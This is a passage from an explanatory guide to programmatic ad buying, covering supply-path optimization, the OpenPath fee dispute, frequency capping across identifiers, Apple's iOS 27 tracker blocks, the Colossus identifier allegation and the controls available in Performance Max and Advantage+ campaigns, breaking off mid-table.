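The trader then picks SSPs. The ANA's 2023 study advised advertisers to use five to seven. A rough calculation shows why so few can be enough. Suppose each SSP carries 60% of the publishers a campaign wants, and each publisher chooses its SSPs independently of one another. Three SSPs then cover 94% of the publishers and five cover 99%, and a sixth and seventh together add less than one point. In practice, a small publisher missing from one SSP is likely to be missing from others, so a short list misses more publishers than this, mostly small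 ones.

In about 2019, Havas cut the number of SSPs it used for a US telecoms client from 42 to seven. According to Digiday, the agency did not know beforehand which ones provided value. It dropped some because they would not share log-level data about their auctions, some because they would not disclose the fees they charged publishers, and others because its traders knew little about them.

Choosing SSPs on those grounds favors the more open ones, so the remaining SSPs are easier to check. The grounds don't cover price or results, and Digiday reports no comparison of the campaign before and after the cuts. As with site lists, the number of SSPs dropped doesn't show how much spending moved.

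The cut also did not guarantee that the 35 exchanges stopped earning from the client. An exchange that Havas had dropped could still sell slots to one that Havas had kept, and take a fee on the sale. To prevent this, a buyer has to switch the exchange off in the list of exchanges and also block it wherever it appears in the supply-chain object.

A buyer that uses fewer sellers has more bargaining power, because it can offer each one a larger share of its budget in return for a stated fee, log-level data and a lower price. In the same period, the agencies GroupM and Goodway Group also negotiated better terms with a smaller number of SSPs, and Goodway arranged low-fee paths through PubMatic. If an agency negotiates, the client's contract should state who keeps the discount, because some intermediaries return money to agencies after the auction.

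Finally, the trader checks how the cut affects both price and reach, because CPM can fall while the cost of reaching each person rises. Suppose a hotel chain keeps 20 SSPs in half of its regions and uses six in the other half, spending $50,000 in each half. With 20 SSPs, it pays a $4 CPM and reaches 4 million people. With six, it pays $3.80 and reaches 3.7 million. The shorter list makes impressions 5% cheaper, but each person reached costs 8% more because the same people see the ads more often.

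### Which path each bid takes

After a person has chosen six SSPs and refused resellers, the recipe site's banner still produces eight requests. The DSP's software decides which to answer and how much to bid on each.

The software mostly uses simple rules, according to Bădică and Bădică. It blocks paths on which the buyer rarely wins, or caps the number of companies in a chain. Intermediaries hide their fees, so the DSP can't calculate what each route costs.

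Both rules can exclude good paths. A buyer may rarely win on a path because many others want its slots, and blocking that path would remove some of the best inventory. A cap on the number of companies favours a short chain with one expensive intermediary over a longer chain of cheap ones. One company that takes 30% leaves the publisher 70 cents of a dollar, while three that take 8% each leave it about 78 cents.

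Bădică and Bădică propose calculating good routes for the whole network in advance and giving them to the DSP as a policy. They conclude that the best routes rarely pass through more than four companies, and that always choosing the cheapest route "starves" the intermediaries. The second finding depends on their model's goal, which is to best balance the gains of the buyer, the publisher and the intermediaries on the route. The model therefore counts an intermediary's income as a benefit, but an advertiser has no reason to pay more for it.

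A person who picks exchanges controls only which routes the software can use. Removing a route the software was using changes where the money goes, but the software still divides the spending among the remaining routes. This becomes contentious when the company that runs the software also owns one of the routes.

### The dispute over OpenPath

The Trade Desk launched OpenPath in 2022 to connect its DSP to publishers without an SSP in between. Thousands of publishers use it, including the television group A+E Networks. Buyers pay nothing extra for it, and publishers typically pay about 5% of the advertiser's spending, according to Digiday's *Media buyers shift spend from The Trade Desk’s OpenPath over transparency concerns*.

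That article, from late 2025, describes several US buyers, all speaking anonymously, who had paused or stopped buying through OpenPath. An executive at a large agency group said the group had stopped in the autumn. It estimated that OpenPath's cost was competitive with that of SSPs, but it could not tell clients with confidence what they were paying for. Another buyer estimated that OpenPath cost 10% to 15% more than buying directly from a publisher.

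Adweek then named two of the largest agency groups in *Dentsu and WPP Quietly Exited The Trade Desk’s OpenPath Over Hidden Fees* (Ostwal, 2026), published on 19 February 2026. The report relied on text messages from a source at Dentsu and on an unnamed WPP executive, according to The Digital Voice's *‘It’s Big’*. BestMediaInfo's *WPP and Dentsu pull back from The Trade Desk’s OpenPath* reports that Dentsu had used OpenPath since its launch before disabling it, while WPP had moved away soon after its introduction. WPP had therefore made its decision before Adweek reported it.

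Both groups were reportedly concerned about fees they couldn't see and about not knowing clearly where ads ran. WPP was also concerned that OpenPath overlapped with services that agencies sell.

Digiday's *A cynic's guide to the most transparent dispute in programmatic history* (2026) argues that OpenPath bypasses agencies' trading desks and reduces the margin they earn from supply-path optimization. With no SSP in the chain, agencies also can't get money back from one after the auction. Agencies can have a financial motive to object and still be right that the price is unclear.

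Ian Colley, The Trade Desk's chief marketing officer, replied that the company "doesn't push spend to OpenPath". He said OpenPath is one path to impressions that an advertiser would be targeting anyway, offered at cost with no hidden fees. He said advertisers end up on it because it is the cleanest and most cost-efficient path. Rahul Kapoor, a vice president at the company, also denied hidden costs, according to MediaPost's *The Trade Desk's OpenRow Debate Could Mean Churn In Programmatic Ecosystem* (2026).

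An executive at a global brand said about 80% of its spending on the platform was going through OpenPath, according to BestMediaInfo's account of the Adweek report. Digiday had put the usual share for agencies at up to 10% to 20%. The 80% figure shows how much of a brand's budget can depend on a choice that the DSP's software makes bid by bid. It doesn't prove that The Trade Desk steers spending to its own route, since an algorithm selecting only for the best price could have produced the same share.

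The prices are just as hard to interpret from outside. AdExchanger, citing Digiday, says several publishers report double-digit growth in CPMs through OpenPath. Advertisers may be paying more, but lower fees could also explain the growth, since a publisher whose fee falls from 15% to 5% receives 12% more from the same bid.

Part of the estimated 10% to 15% premium also has an innocent explanation. A publisher has to charge 5.3% more than in a direct sale to earn the same net income after a 5% fee. The rest could come from higher price floors, stronger competing bids or a margin that The Trade Desk keeps.

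An advertiser could test this with a regional split, buying slots on the same sites through OpenPath in one half and through an SSP in the other, then comparing the prices it paid. To work out how much the companies in the middle kept, it would also need publishers to supply the amounts they received.

A separate dispute has become mixed up with this one. In March 2026 Publicis advised some clients to stop using The Trade Desk. Publicis said an audit had found that the company applied its DSP fee to other charges and billed clients for tools without evidence that they had agreed to them. The Trade Desk disputed this description. Digiday reports that Omnicom then announced its own audit, though Omnicom's internal review had found no problems. These allegations concern the DSP's charges, so they are not evidence about what OpenPath costs.

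Other agencies have kept using it. Coegi, an independent agency, told Digiday that it had seen no negative results and expected to spend more. Stagwell, a larger group, does not share its rivals' concerns about OpenPath, according to Digiday's *As holdcos sour on The Trade Desk, Stagwell goes all in*. Stagwell has also agreed to build The Trade Desk's AI agents into its own buying systems.

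## Limiting how often one person sees an ad

When the hotel chain cut its exchanges from 20 to six, the same people saw its ads more often. A buyer can limit this repetition with a frequency cap. According to PPC Land's *Frequency capping*, a cap sets a maximum number of impressions, a period and the unit the limit applies to, such as three impressions a week per device.

When a bid request arrives, the DSP reads the viewer's identifier and looks up how many of the campaign's ads it has shown to that identifier in the period. If the count has reached the limit, the DSP does not bid. If it bids, wins and shows the ad, the count rises by one. The DSP counts identifiers because it cannot detect who is looking at the screen.

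Without a cap, the software buys the cheapest impressions it can find, and PPC Land points out that a large share of those come from the heaviest users of the web. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) describes an extreme case in which the food-delivery company Deliveroo showed one Facebook user 6,175 ads over 118 days of use, or about 52 a day. Facebook's caps applied to single campaigns, so an advertiser with many campaigns could show one person this many ads without exceeding any cap.

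### What a cap does to reach and price

Suppose a museum has $6,000 to spend in a week on an audience of 1 million people. Of these, 100,000 are heavy web users, who each see 30 available ad slots a week at a $2 CPM. The other 900,000 each see three slots at a $4 CPM. The software buys the cheapest slots first.

| Cap per person per week | Impressions | People reached | Average CPM | Money spent |
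|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | $2.00 | $6,000 |
| Three | 1,650,000 | 550,000 | $3.64 | $6,000 |
| One | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $3.80 | $3,800 |

A cap of three raises the price of an impression by 82% but cuts the cost of reaching a person from 6 cents to about 1.1 cents. A cap of one reaches everybody but leaves $2,200 unspent, because the museum runs out of people it may still show ads to. In a real campaign, the software would probably then bid more for slots it had been losing, which would raise the price further.

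The period of a cap matters as well as the count. Caps of one ad a day and seven ads a week allow the same weekly total, but under the weekly cap all seven ads can run on Monday morning. The daily cap spaces them out, and someone who goes online only on Sundays sees at most one ad a week. Google's DSP has allowed periods of up to 30 days since the end of February 2025, according to Google's *Manage frequency with frequency caps*.

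A trader also chooses the level at which to count views. If the museum rotates five ads and caps each at three views a week, one person can see 15. A cap of three on the whole campaign limits that person to three, though a second campaign would have its own count. Microsoft's platform also offers a cap for the whole advertiser, and Microsoft's *Applying frequency and recency caps* explains that everything under such a cap shares one allowance. One busy line item can therefore use up the allowance and keep the others from showing that person anything. When caps at several levels conflict, the strictest applies.

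### One person, 24 showings

Suppose a woman reads the news in browsers on her laptop and phone, plays a game app on the phone and watches a streaming service on her television. The software has a different identifier for her in each of these four places, so it counts her as four people. The museum sets a cap of three ads a week but buys through two DSPs, which do not share their counts.

most showings = cap × identifiers × separate counts = 3 × 4 × 2 = 24

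Both DSPs have enforced the cap correctly. Neither report shows a problem, since each lists four people reached three times. Together, the reports show eight people who each saw three ads, when one person saw all 24.

Lowering the cap is a poor remedy, because even a cap of one showing a week per identifier lets one person see the ad eight times. Moving the whole budget to one DSP cuts the maximum to 12. Recognising the four identifiers as one person, while keeping both DSPs, cuts it to six. Doing both cuts it to three. Any money the museum spends on Meta or Amazon adds a separate count, since AI Digital's *Frequency Capping Explained* notes that each of these platforms may apply its own frequency rules.

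The opposite error occurs when several people share an identifier. If a couple and their daughter watch the same television and the DSP counts by household, a cap of three a week may let the father see all three ads on Monday evening, leaving none for the other two until the following week. If the museum wants each of them to see three, it needs a household cap of nine, which also lets the father see all nine. The DSP can apply a cap to each person only if it can tell who is watching.

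### What each identifier counts

| Identifier | What it stands for | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookie | One browser, across many sites | The count restarts if the viewer clears cookies; Safari blocks these cookies |
| Publisher's own identifier | One browser or account, on one publisher's sites | Each publisher adds a separate count |
| Advertising identifier of a phone or television | One device, across apps | Everyone who uses the device shares a count |
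| Email-based identifier | One email address, across sites and devices | A person with two addresses has two counts |
| IP address | One internet connection | A household shares a count, which restarts if the address changes |

Of these, only the email-based identifier is designed to follow one person from device to device. Help Net Security's *Safari blocks trackers that turn your email into a tracking ID* (2026) describes how it works. When a reader logs in to a site or signs up for a newsletter, an outside company receives their email address, creates an identifier permanently linked to it and returns the identifier to the page. Other sites where the reader gives the same address get a matching identifier, so a DSP can count that person's ad views together.

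Most readers don't log in. Permutive, a company that handles publishers' audience data, puts the coverage of identifiers at about 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. More are lost when companies pass identifiers to one another, with an estimated 40% to 70% of an audience list failing to match at each transfer. These figures don't measure how often an identifier that does arrive belongs to somebody else. That error would harm a frequency cap more than a missing identifier, because the DSP would act on it.

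### Requests without an identifier

If a request has no usable identifier, the software has to refuse it, estimate how often the person has seen the ad, or ignore the cap. Google's DSP refuses CTV slots when the campaign has a cap and the request carries none of the identifiers it supports. On the web, it may estimate the count with a model trained on historical data. Such a model might keep the average number of showings close to the limit, but it can't identify which viewers have already passed that limit. In Microsoft's Xandr platform, the trader chooses whether the cap also covers users without cookies, according to ADvendio, whose software connects to Xandr.

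Refusing these slots also leaves a campaign with fewer slots to bid on, regardless of how often anyone has seen the ad. The *PMP Troubleshooting Guide* from Kargo, a company that sells ad slots, warns that a capped campaign in Google's DSP bids only for users with cookies. In its example, 30% of requests have cookies, so the cap removes the other 70%. Raising the cap doesn't help, because those requests still have no identifier. Kargo therefore recommends removing caps altogether.

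Kargo earns more when campaigns spend more, and its description is stricter than Google's, which mentions modelling. Still, a trader who sets a cap of 100 a day, expecting it to have no effect, may find that the campaign has stopped buying most Safari traffic. That can raise costs. Digiday reports that across more than ten publishers in August 2026, slots without identifiers sold for an average of 42% less than Chrome slots. If a Chrome slot costs $4 per thousand impressions, the comparable Safari slot costs about $2.32, and a cap that excludes it pushes the budget towards the more expensive browser.

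### Apple's changes in 2025 and 2026

Apple had already removed the two easiest ways to count how often one person sees an ad. Safari has blocked all cross-site cookies since 2020, and iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to read the phone's advertising identifier since April 2021. According to Schiff's *Apple’s Latest Privacy Move In iOS 27 Hits Different Than ATT*, the permission requirement made a once-routine signal much scarcer. Google also planned to end third-party cookies in Chrome but abandoned the plan, so counting still works much better in Chrome than in Safari.

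Identity companies filled part of the gap in Safari with email-based identifiers. Others used fingerprinting, which recognises a device from characteristics such as its screen and fonts. According to Singular's *iOS 26*, Apple strengthened Safari's protection against fingerprinting in 2025. In 2026, Apple targeted the email-based identifiers.

iOS 27, released on 14 September 2026, stops pages in Safari from contacting LiveRamp, ID5, Permutive, Audigent and Unified ID 2.0, an identifier backed by The Trade Desk. Because the block covers whole domains, a company can't escape it by rewording its requests. It also caught The Trade Desk's own ad server, as Hercher (2026), in *Apple’s Latest Operating System Blocks The Trade Desk From Serving Ads*, reported. The company had kept its system for matching identifiers on the same domain as its ads, according to AdExchanger's *How Data And Ad Tech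 Vendors Are Preparing For The iOS 27*. Some advertisers paid for ads that never appeared. A DSP that counts wins instead of displayed ads would have used up their caps on those empty slots as well.

Apple lifted the block on the ad server in a test version of iOS 27.2 but kept the other blocks. In a 19 October post, its engineers argued that an identity company is tracking people even if it keeps each client's data separate, because it holds data on those people from many companies. AdExchanger's *Apple Publishes Its Plan To Wipe Out Web Tracking* quotes the post at length.

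By early December, a test version of iOS 27.3 had replaced the published list of blocked companies with a private one that Apple can update every few hours. Sources in AdExchanger's *WebKit Is Switching To A Secret Vendor Blocklist In The Latest Version* said the list holds a few hundred names, but their tests had found only the original five companies blocked. All the companies Apple first targeted have set up new domains to get around the block, and Apple could block those too.

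Losing these identifiers can lead a campaign to show one person too many ads or none. If the DSP falls back on each publisher's own identifier, it counts a Safari user who reads ten news sites as ten people, so a cap of three ads a week allows 30. If it refuses to bid without a shared identifier, that reader sees none of the campaign's ads. Many DSPs bid only for slots they can target, so the second result is likely to be common.

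Early figures are consistent with this. Digiday reports that bid rates on iOS fell 14% between 15 September and 8 October among publishers that use the ad-tech company Aditude, then recovered to about 8% below their earlier level. On Macs they fell about 25%. But these figures include the effect of The Trade Desk's accidental block, and only 3.8% of impressions had moved to the new software, so they are weak evidence so far of the lasting effect of the missing identifiers.

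### Repetition on television

Frequency caps on connected TV (CTV) still fail, even though clearing cookies doesn't erase a television's identifier. Google's DSP can count ads across all the apps on one television if each request carries the television's advertising identifier. It also accepts substitute identifiers from the publisher or the exchange, and identifiers that last for only one viewing session.

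These substitutes can let one person see an ad more often than the cap is meant to allow. If five streaming services each use their own identifier for the same television, a cap of three showings a week allows 15. If an app issues a new identifier every evening, the same cap allows three showings an evening, or 21 a week. In both cases the DSP's reports show that nobody saw the ad more than three times that week.

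Weekly caps also don't stop an ad from running three times in one break. Publishers can set separate limits per break or per programme in Google Ad Manager, which many of them use to choose which ad to show. Google's *Line items* explains that these limits work only if the ad request includes a user identifier and details of the break. If the identifier is missing, an ad with one of these limits runs anyway and may repeat, while an ad with a daily or weekly limit does not run at all.

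Guaranteed deals weaken caps further, because Google's DSP prioritizes delivering the agreed volume over the campaign's cap. The guaranteed ads still count toward the cap. Suppose the cap is five ads a week, and a guaranteed sports deal shows one household five by Wednesday. The campaign's auction line items, which the advertiser is free to stop, won't buy more ads for that household that week, but the deal may still show it a sixth and a seventh.

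### How many showings are worth paying for

The reliable way to choose a frequency cap is to assign different caps to people at random and compare how much each group buys. Past delivery reports can't show how high the cap should be. If people who saw ten ads bought more than people who saw two, the ads may not be the reason, because they also spent more time online and may shop there more anyway.

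*An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Retargeted Advertising* (Sahni, Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2019) tested frequency caps at BuildDirect, an online seller of home-improvement products, on ads shown to people who had recently visited its site. The experiment included more than 230,000 visitors over four weeks, with caps ranging from no ads to 15 a day, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *With “Retargeted” Advertising, Sooner Is Better Than Later* (2019).

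The ads caused 14.6% more users to return to the site within four weeks. If 100 out of 1,000 users would have returned without the ads, about 115 did with them. A third of the effect of the first week's ads came on the first day, and half within the first two days. Ads in the second week worked better on people who had been assigned some ads in the first.

These results are more informative about a cap's period than about its count. A flat cap of one ad a day for four weeks would allow as much spending on day 25, when little effect remains, as on day one. A higher cap in the first days and a lower one afterwards fits the evidence better. The trader can set this up with separate line items for recent and older visitors, but the recent visitors should still get some ads, because late advertising alone might not work.

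A rise in return visits doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in sales, though. In a different retargeting test, Johnson and his co-authors found that ads raised visits to a retailer's site by 17% and purchases by 11%. The BuildDirect experiment also relied on cookies and Google user identifiers, so a person assigned to see no ads on a laptop could still have seen them on a phone. This makes the groups more alike, so the experiment probably understates the effect.

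Johnson also worked with Randall Lewis and David Reiley on an experiment at Yahoo, which covered two consecutive week-long campaigns and 3 million customers of a national clothing retailer. *When Less Is More*, their Marketing Science paper, reports that the ads raised the retailer's sales by 3.6% compared with a control group. More than 80% of the effect came from purchases in shops, according to INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017). A retailer that chose its cap by counting only online orders would miss most of the ads' effect on sales.

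According to its title, the team's companion study found that repetition makes ads more effective. GlobeNewswire's *What Advertisers Need to Know About Turning Online Advertising into Store Traffic* (2015) adds that the ads worked especially well on the retailer's most active customers and those who lived near a shop. But *Multicell experiments for marginal treatment effect estimation of digital ads* (2023) reports that no known study has detected effects of repeated exposures on purchases. The two claims about repetition are hard to reconcile, and the 3.6% does not help because it compares the whole campaign with no campaign.

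Comparing caps is difficult partly because it takes a large sample. The error in an experiment shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people. If a cap of five sold 1.2% more than a cap of three, an experiment like Yahoo's would need about 27 million people to detect the difference as clearly as Yahoo's detected the 3.6% increase. Few advertisers have that many customers. A small test that finds no difference between two caps is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

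The rule itself is simple:

gain from one more showing = rise in the chance of an order × profit per order − price of the showing

At a $4 CPM, showing someone an ad one more time costs 0.4 cents. If an order brings $50 in profit, the extra showing breaks even if it produces one more order per 12,500 people. At $5 in profit, it needs one per 1,250. The right cap therefore depends on the product and the price of the ad slots as well as viewers' patience.

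The right frequency cap also depends on the ad. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019) reviews research in which ads wore out at different rates in different campaigns, and a laboratory experiment in which high-quality ads did not wear out. An advertiser that replaces a worn-out ad may not need to lower its cap.

### The caps that platforms suggest

| Figure | Showings a week | What it is |
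|---|---|---|
| Meta's analysis | 1 to 2 | A minimum that captured much of the possible effect on the brand |
| Kargo's "natural frequency" | About 7 | What viewers see on Kargo's slots with no cap, by the company's own account |
| Google's fixed limit on YouTube sponsorships | Up to 56 | A ceiling of eight a day per account |
| Highest cap in the BuildDirect experiment | Up to 105 | A test condition of 15 a day |

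The figures differ so much partly because they have different purposes. *Multicell experiments* cites Meta's analysis, notes that The Trade Desk's guidance differs substantially and concludes that advertisers should test caps for themselves. Meta measured effects on the brand, so its figure may not apply to an advertiser that wants orders this week. Google's limit of eight a day is meant to prevent annoyance, and advertisers can't change it. A buyer who treats it as a recommendation would show the same person up to 56 ads a week.

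Low frequency caps used to be common. *Adscape* (2014) inferred caps by looking for ads that many of the observed visitors saw exactly the same number of times and none saw more often. Only 312 ads showed this pattern clearly, and most of those had low caps. In Google's ordinary display campaigns, advertisers can also let the software set the frequency instead of choosing a cap themselves.

### The Colossus dispute

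All these calculations assume that the identifier in the request belongs to the person who will see the ad. In May 2024 Adalytics alleged that Colossus SSP, owned by Direct Digital Holdings, had repeatedly put the wrong user identifiers in its bid requests. AdExchanger's *Adalytics Claims Colossus SSP Is Misdeclaring IDs In Its Bid Requests* describes how Adalytics compared data logs with what Chrome's developer tools showed in the browser. Adalytics also found that the substituted identifiers matched users on whom The Trade Desk's DSP had recently bid high prices.

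Suppose 100 ordinary readers visit a site, and every request carries the identifier of one frequent shopper. With a cap of three a week, the DSP buys three impressions, counts them as the shopper's and stops. The other 97 readers don't see the ad. The shopper hasn't seen it either, but the DSP now won't show it to her on other sites. If each request instead carries a different borrowed identifier, one reader can see the ad on every page, because no view counts towards that reader's own limit. The advertiser also pays the price of reaching a shopper for readers it knows nothing about.

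Colossus's requests reached The Trade Desk through BidSwitch, an intermediary that connects SSPs with DSPs. Digiday explained that Colossus could have reported the wrong BidSwitch identifier, which BidSwitch would then have translated into the wrong identifier for The Trade Desk. Direct Digital replied that Digiday had confused two separate fields in the bid request.

The company called the report "false and misleading" and said it planned legal action, according to The Drum's *Supply-side provider Colossus accused of misrepresenting user IDs in ad auctions* (2024). Adalytics stood by its work and said that 14 technical experts had reviewed it before publication.

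The allegation has some independent support. Digiday reported that one buyer stopped working with Colossus after running its own tests. The tests found mismatched identifiers at many ad-tech companies, but those from Colossus never matched. A single wrong identifier isn't proof of deceit, because mismatches are common. A technical fault could also produce a total failure to match, and the buyer's tests don't show whether the cause was a fault or deceit. Adalytics' finding that the substituted identifiers belonged to valuable users is harder to explain as an accident, and Colossus had the most reason to contest it.

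In August 2025 a federal court in Texas permanently dismissed an investors' suit against Direct Digital over its optimistic statements about moving away from cookies, as Bloomberg Law's *Direct Digital Sheds Investor Suit Over Impact of User ID Shift* (2025) reports. The judge found that the statements did not amount to fraud, which leaves open whether Colossus sent the wrong identifiers.

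## Setting limits when the platform runs the campaign

A trader who buys through a DSP can set a frequency cap, even if the cap doesn't always hold. Google lists no such setting among the controls for Performance Max, its most automated campaign type. One Performance Max campaign buys ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover feed and the Display Network, a collection of outside websites and apps. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal such as a target cost per order, and text and pictures for the ads. Google's software sets the bids, divides the budget among the channels, picks the audience and can produce part of the advertising. Google recommends Performance Max to advertisers who want results "without restricting where your ads appear".

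Meta sells similar automation on Facebook and Instagram as Advantage+. Both companies still give advertisers plenty of settings, but many of those settings do not limit anything.

### Rules and hints

A rule rejects an impression however well the software expects it to perform. A hint only gives the software a place to start looking.

In an ordinary Google Search campaign, the keyword "walking boots" limits a shop's ad to searches that match it. In Performance Max, the shop can enter the same words as a search theme, which Search Engine Land describes as an optional suggestion. The software may also buy searches for "gifts for dad" if it predicts that they will lead to orders. The shop can upload its list of past customers as an audience signal, but this doesn't limit the campaign either. According to Google's *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns*, the campaign may also show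 ads to people outside the signal if they seem likely to buy.

| Setting | Rule or hint | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google: excluded sites, apps and videos | Rule | The whole account |
| Google: excluded topics, and excluded words on pages and videos | Rule, though Google doesn't guarantee that it catches everything | The whole account |
| Google: negative keywords and excluded brands | Rule | Search and Shopping ads only |
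| Google: excluded ages, devices and customer lists | Rule | One campaign |
| Google: search themes and audience signals | Hint | One group of ads |
| Meta: location, minimum age, language, excluded customer lists | Rule | One set of ads |
| Meta: age range, gender, interests, included customer lists | Hint | One set of ads |

Google doesn't offer an inclusion list for Performance Max. The boot shop can exclude sites but can't limit its ads to sites it chooses, so its list will always be missing some new sites. Each exclusion also applies to every campaign in the account, so a shop that wants a strict list for one product and a loose one for another needs two accounts. A manager account can hold both lists and apply each to the right account.

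For months advertisers had reason to doubt that some of these exclusions worked. Google stated in its documentation that site exclusions set through its API, the interface that lets other software change a campaign, did not control Performance Max. Search Engine Land's *Google reverses stance on Performance Max campaign controls* reports that Google acknowledged these exclusions did control it after research by the ad-tech firm Optmyzr.

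Negative keywords stop an ad from appearing on certain searches, but they don't block it elsewhere. If the boot shop adds "second-hand", its ads stop appearing on searches for second-hand boots but can still run on web pages and YouTube videos about them unless the shop also enters the word in a separate account-wide list. A campaign can have up to 10,000 negative keywords and an account 1,000, according to Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max*. Negative keywords don't match close variants, so the shop needs a separate entry for each misspelling of a rival's name. Brand exclusions cover common misspellings and foreign scripts automatically. Neither control works on hotel ads inside Performance Max.

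At Meta, the main issue is the audience, because most of the ad space it sells is in its own apps. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Audience*, advertisers using the feature can set a minimum age between 18 and 25 but no maximum. A whisky brand can therefore keep its ads from anyone under 21, but a retirement home that enters ages 60 to 65 is only making a suggestion and must switch the feature off to enforce that range. Gender is also a suggestion. Jon Loomer's *How Advantage+ Audience Works*, a practitioner's guide, explains that Meta may show men ads for a product meant for women if it expects better results.

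Google's help pages describe frequency caps for Display and Video campaigns. EMARKETER's *Google expands frequency controls to help curb ad fatigue across campaigns* warns that Performance Max may show people the same ad repeatedly if the software favours ads that perform well. The nearest substitute for a cap in Performance Max is to exclude a list of past customers. This stops ads to people who have already bought, but not to people who have seen the ad ten times and don't want the product.

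Placement reports arrived last. Until February 2026, the Performance Max report on where ads had run existed but was empty, according to a user quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Now Shows PMax Placement Report Details* (2026). It now lists each placement with its type, network and impressions, which is enough to find an unsuitable site and exclude it. The report doesn't include spending or orders, so traders can't rank sites by results as they can with a DSP's delivery report.

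### The limits that Google added later

Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers in November 2021. Many of its present limits came much later.

| Limit or report | When advertisers got it |
|---|---|
| Excluded brands, for one campaign | New in August 2023 |
| Negative keywords, for one campaign | Trial in 2024, everyone from early 2025 |
| Results by channel | Data from June 2025 |
| Age and device settings | Everyone by August 2025 |
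| Excluded customer lists | March 2026 |
| Priorities and spending limits by channel | Announced October 2026 |
| Excluded household incomes | Trial for some advertisers, November 2026 |

Before 2025, an advertiser that wanted negative keywords in a single campaign had to request them from Google. In a May 2024 copy of the request form, Google steered applicants towards account-wide settings and advised against using negative keywords to improve performance, because its software did so automatically. It also asked, "Are you willing to allow Google AI to optimize as designed for your campaign?" and required applicants who answered no to explain why.

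Google's stated reason for holding back negative keywords was that they were unnecessary and could reduce sales. When it released the feature to everyone, *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features* (Akabas, 2025) called it "much-requested" and presented it mainly as a way to keep a brand away from unsuitable searches. In August 2025, Google still maintained that negative keywords "aren't always needed" (*Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*, 2025).

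The reports may have created some of the demand. From June 2025, advertisers could see how a campaign divided its money among channels, and 16 months later Google announced a way to change the division. Google does not always update its documentation as soon as it adds a control. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google opens PMax household income exclusions to select advertisers* that some advertisers could already exclude any of seven income brackets while the help page still listed only age and gender.

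### Priorities and percentages

The October 2026 settings let an advertiser mark a channel as high or low priority. The software funds high-priority channels first and can spend what remains on the others. The advertiser can also limit a low-priority channel to a percentage of the daily budget, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Introduces Channel Prioritization And Budget Allocation*.

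In Performance Max, Google puts Search, YouTube, Discover, Gmail and Maps into a single group. If the boot shop finds that Search brings orders at half the cost of YouTube, it can't favour Search. It can only limit the Display Network and Search Partners (outside sites that show Google's search ads). The software then allocates the money saved within Google's own group.

The percentage limit is also looser than it looks. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Gives You More Channel Control* explains that it applies to the budget the advertiser sets, whatever the campaign actually spends. A 10% limit on a $1,000 daily budget allows $100, which is a quarter of the total if the campaign spends only $400 that day. Raising the budget to $2,000 doubles the allowance, even if the advertiser only wanted more Search ads. Google treats any limit above 0% as a target that it tries to meet, while a 0% limit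 blocks the channel.

Ranking channels by priority often has little effect on its own. If a campaign has a target cost per order and spends only $600 of its $1,000 budget, the budget isn't limiting spending on any channel, so ranking them changes almost nothing.

### When a limit costs orders

Google's best argument for letting the software divide the budget is about averages. Suppose the boot shop's campaign spends $2,000 on Search and $1,000 on YouTube.

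| Channel | Orders from the first $1,000 | From the second | From a third, if spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 | 25 | 8 |
| YouTube | 20 | 7 | 3 |

An order costs an average of about $24 on Search and $50 on YouTube. A trader who sees only those averages may block YouTube and move its $1,000 to Search, where the money brings in eight orders instead of the 20 it brought in on YouTube. Software avoids this mistake by comparing what the next dollar would bring in on each channel, which is why Google tells advertisers to judge a campaign by its total result.

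The reasoning holds only if the orders counted are ones the advertiser wants. If 30 of the Search orders came from people who had typed in the shop's name, most of them would probably have bought the boots without an ad. Google's *About brand exclusions* recommends that advertisers exclude such searches if they handle them in a separate campaign and want to avoid paying for people already on their way to the site. Google also says that its method of crediting ads favours those that caused an order, which should reduce the waste. An advertiser can test whether it does by excluding its own name in half of its regions and comparing total sales, including those not credited to any ad.

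Search Engine Journal gives an invented example of a business that collects enquiries through a web form. Google Search and Search Partners both deliver enquiries at $100 each. On Search, 24 of 60 enquiries turn out to be serious, so each serious one costs $250. On Search Partners, only two of 20 are serious, so each costs $1,000. The business could cap Search Partners. It could also report the serious enquiries back to Google so that the software bids for those instead. This would correct the error on every channel and leave the software free to find good partner sites.

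That second remedy is usually better where available. A limit makes more sense when the advertiser wants something that can't be expressed as a result to maximise. A bank that refuses to fund a certain kind of site doesn't want the software to buy ads there, even if they would bring in new accounts cheaply.

Independent evidence on how much the automation adds is harder to find than claims from companies that sell it. Microsoft's *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026) reports that advertisers who use Microsoft's own Performance Max product get 8% more incremental conversions on average, meaning orders or other results that would not have happened otherwise. Microsoft earns more when advertisers shift money into these campaigns. Even if the figure is right, it describes the whole product, so it doesn't show how many conversions an advertiser would lose by adding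 a brand exclusion or blocking a channel.

### What Display & Video 360 buyers can no longer exclude

While Google was adding limits to Performance Max, it was removing some from Display & Video 360, its DSP. Buyers had been able to exclude any of 17 "sensitive categories", such as gambling, alcohol and tragedy, and to exclude pages by an age-style rating.

On 1 October 2026 Google withdrew most of these exclusions for display, video, CTV and audio ads. *Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the replacement, which Google had built for YouTube. The buyer picks one of three inventory modes and can exclude any of ten themes. Google's *Brand suitability* defines the modes by how much swearing, sex, violence, drug use and hurtful language they allow. "Maximum" allows everything that meets Google's standards for carrying ads, "Moderate" excludes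 the strongest material, and "Limited" also excludes milder swearing and suggestive scenes, which rules out many popular music videos. The themes are family content, fighting games, mature games, sensitive health topics, health information from less established sources (on YouTube only), recent news, sensitive news, news from sources that Google doesn't feature, politics and religion.

Suppose an airline refuses to advertise beside political coverage, reports of plane crashes or anything about gambling. In September its trader ticked three boxes.

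| What the airline wants to avoid | Box until 30 September | Nearest setting now | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political coverage | Politics | Politics theme | Roughly the same pages |
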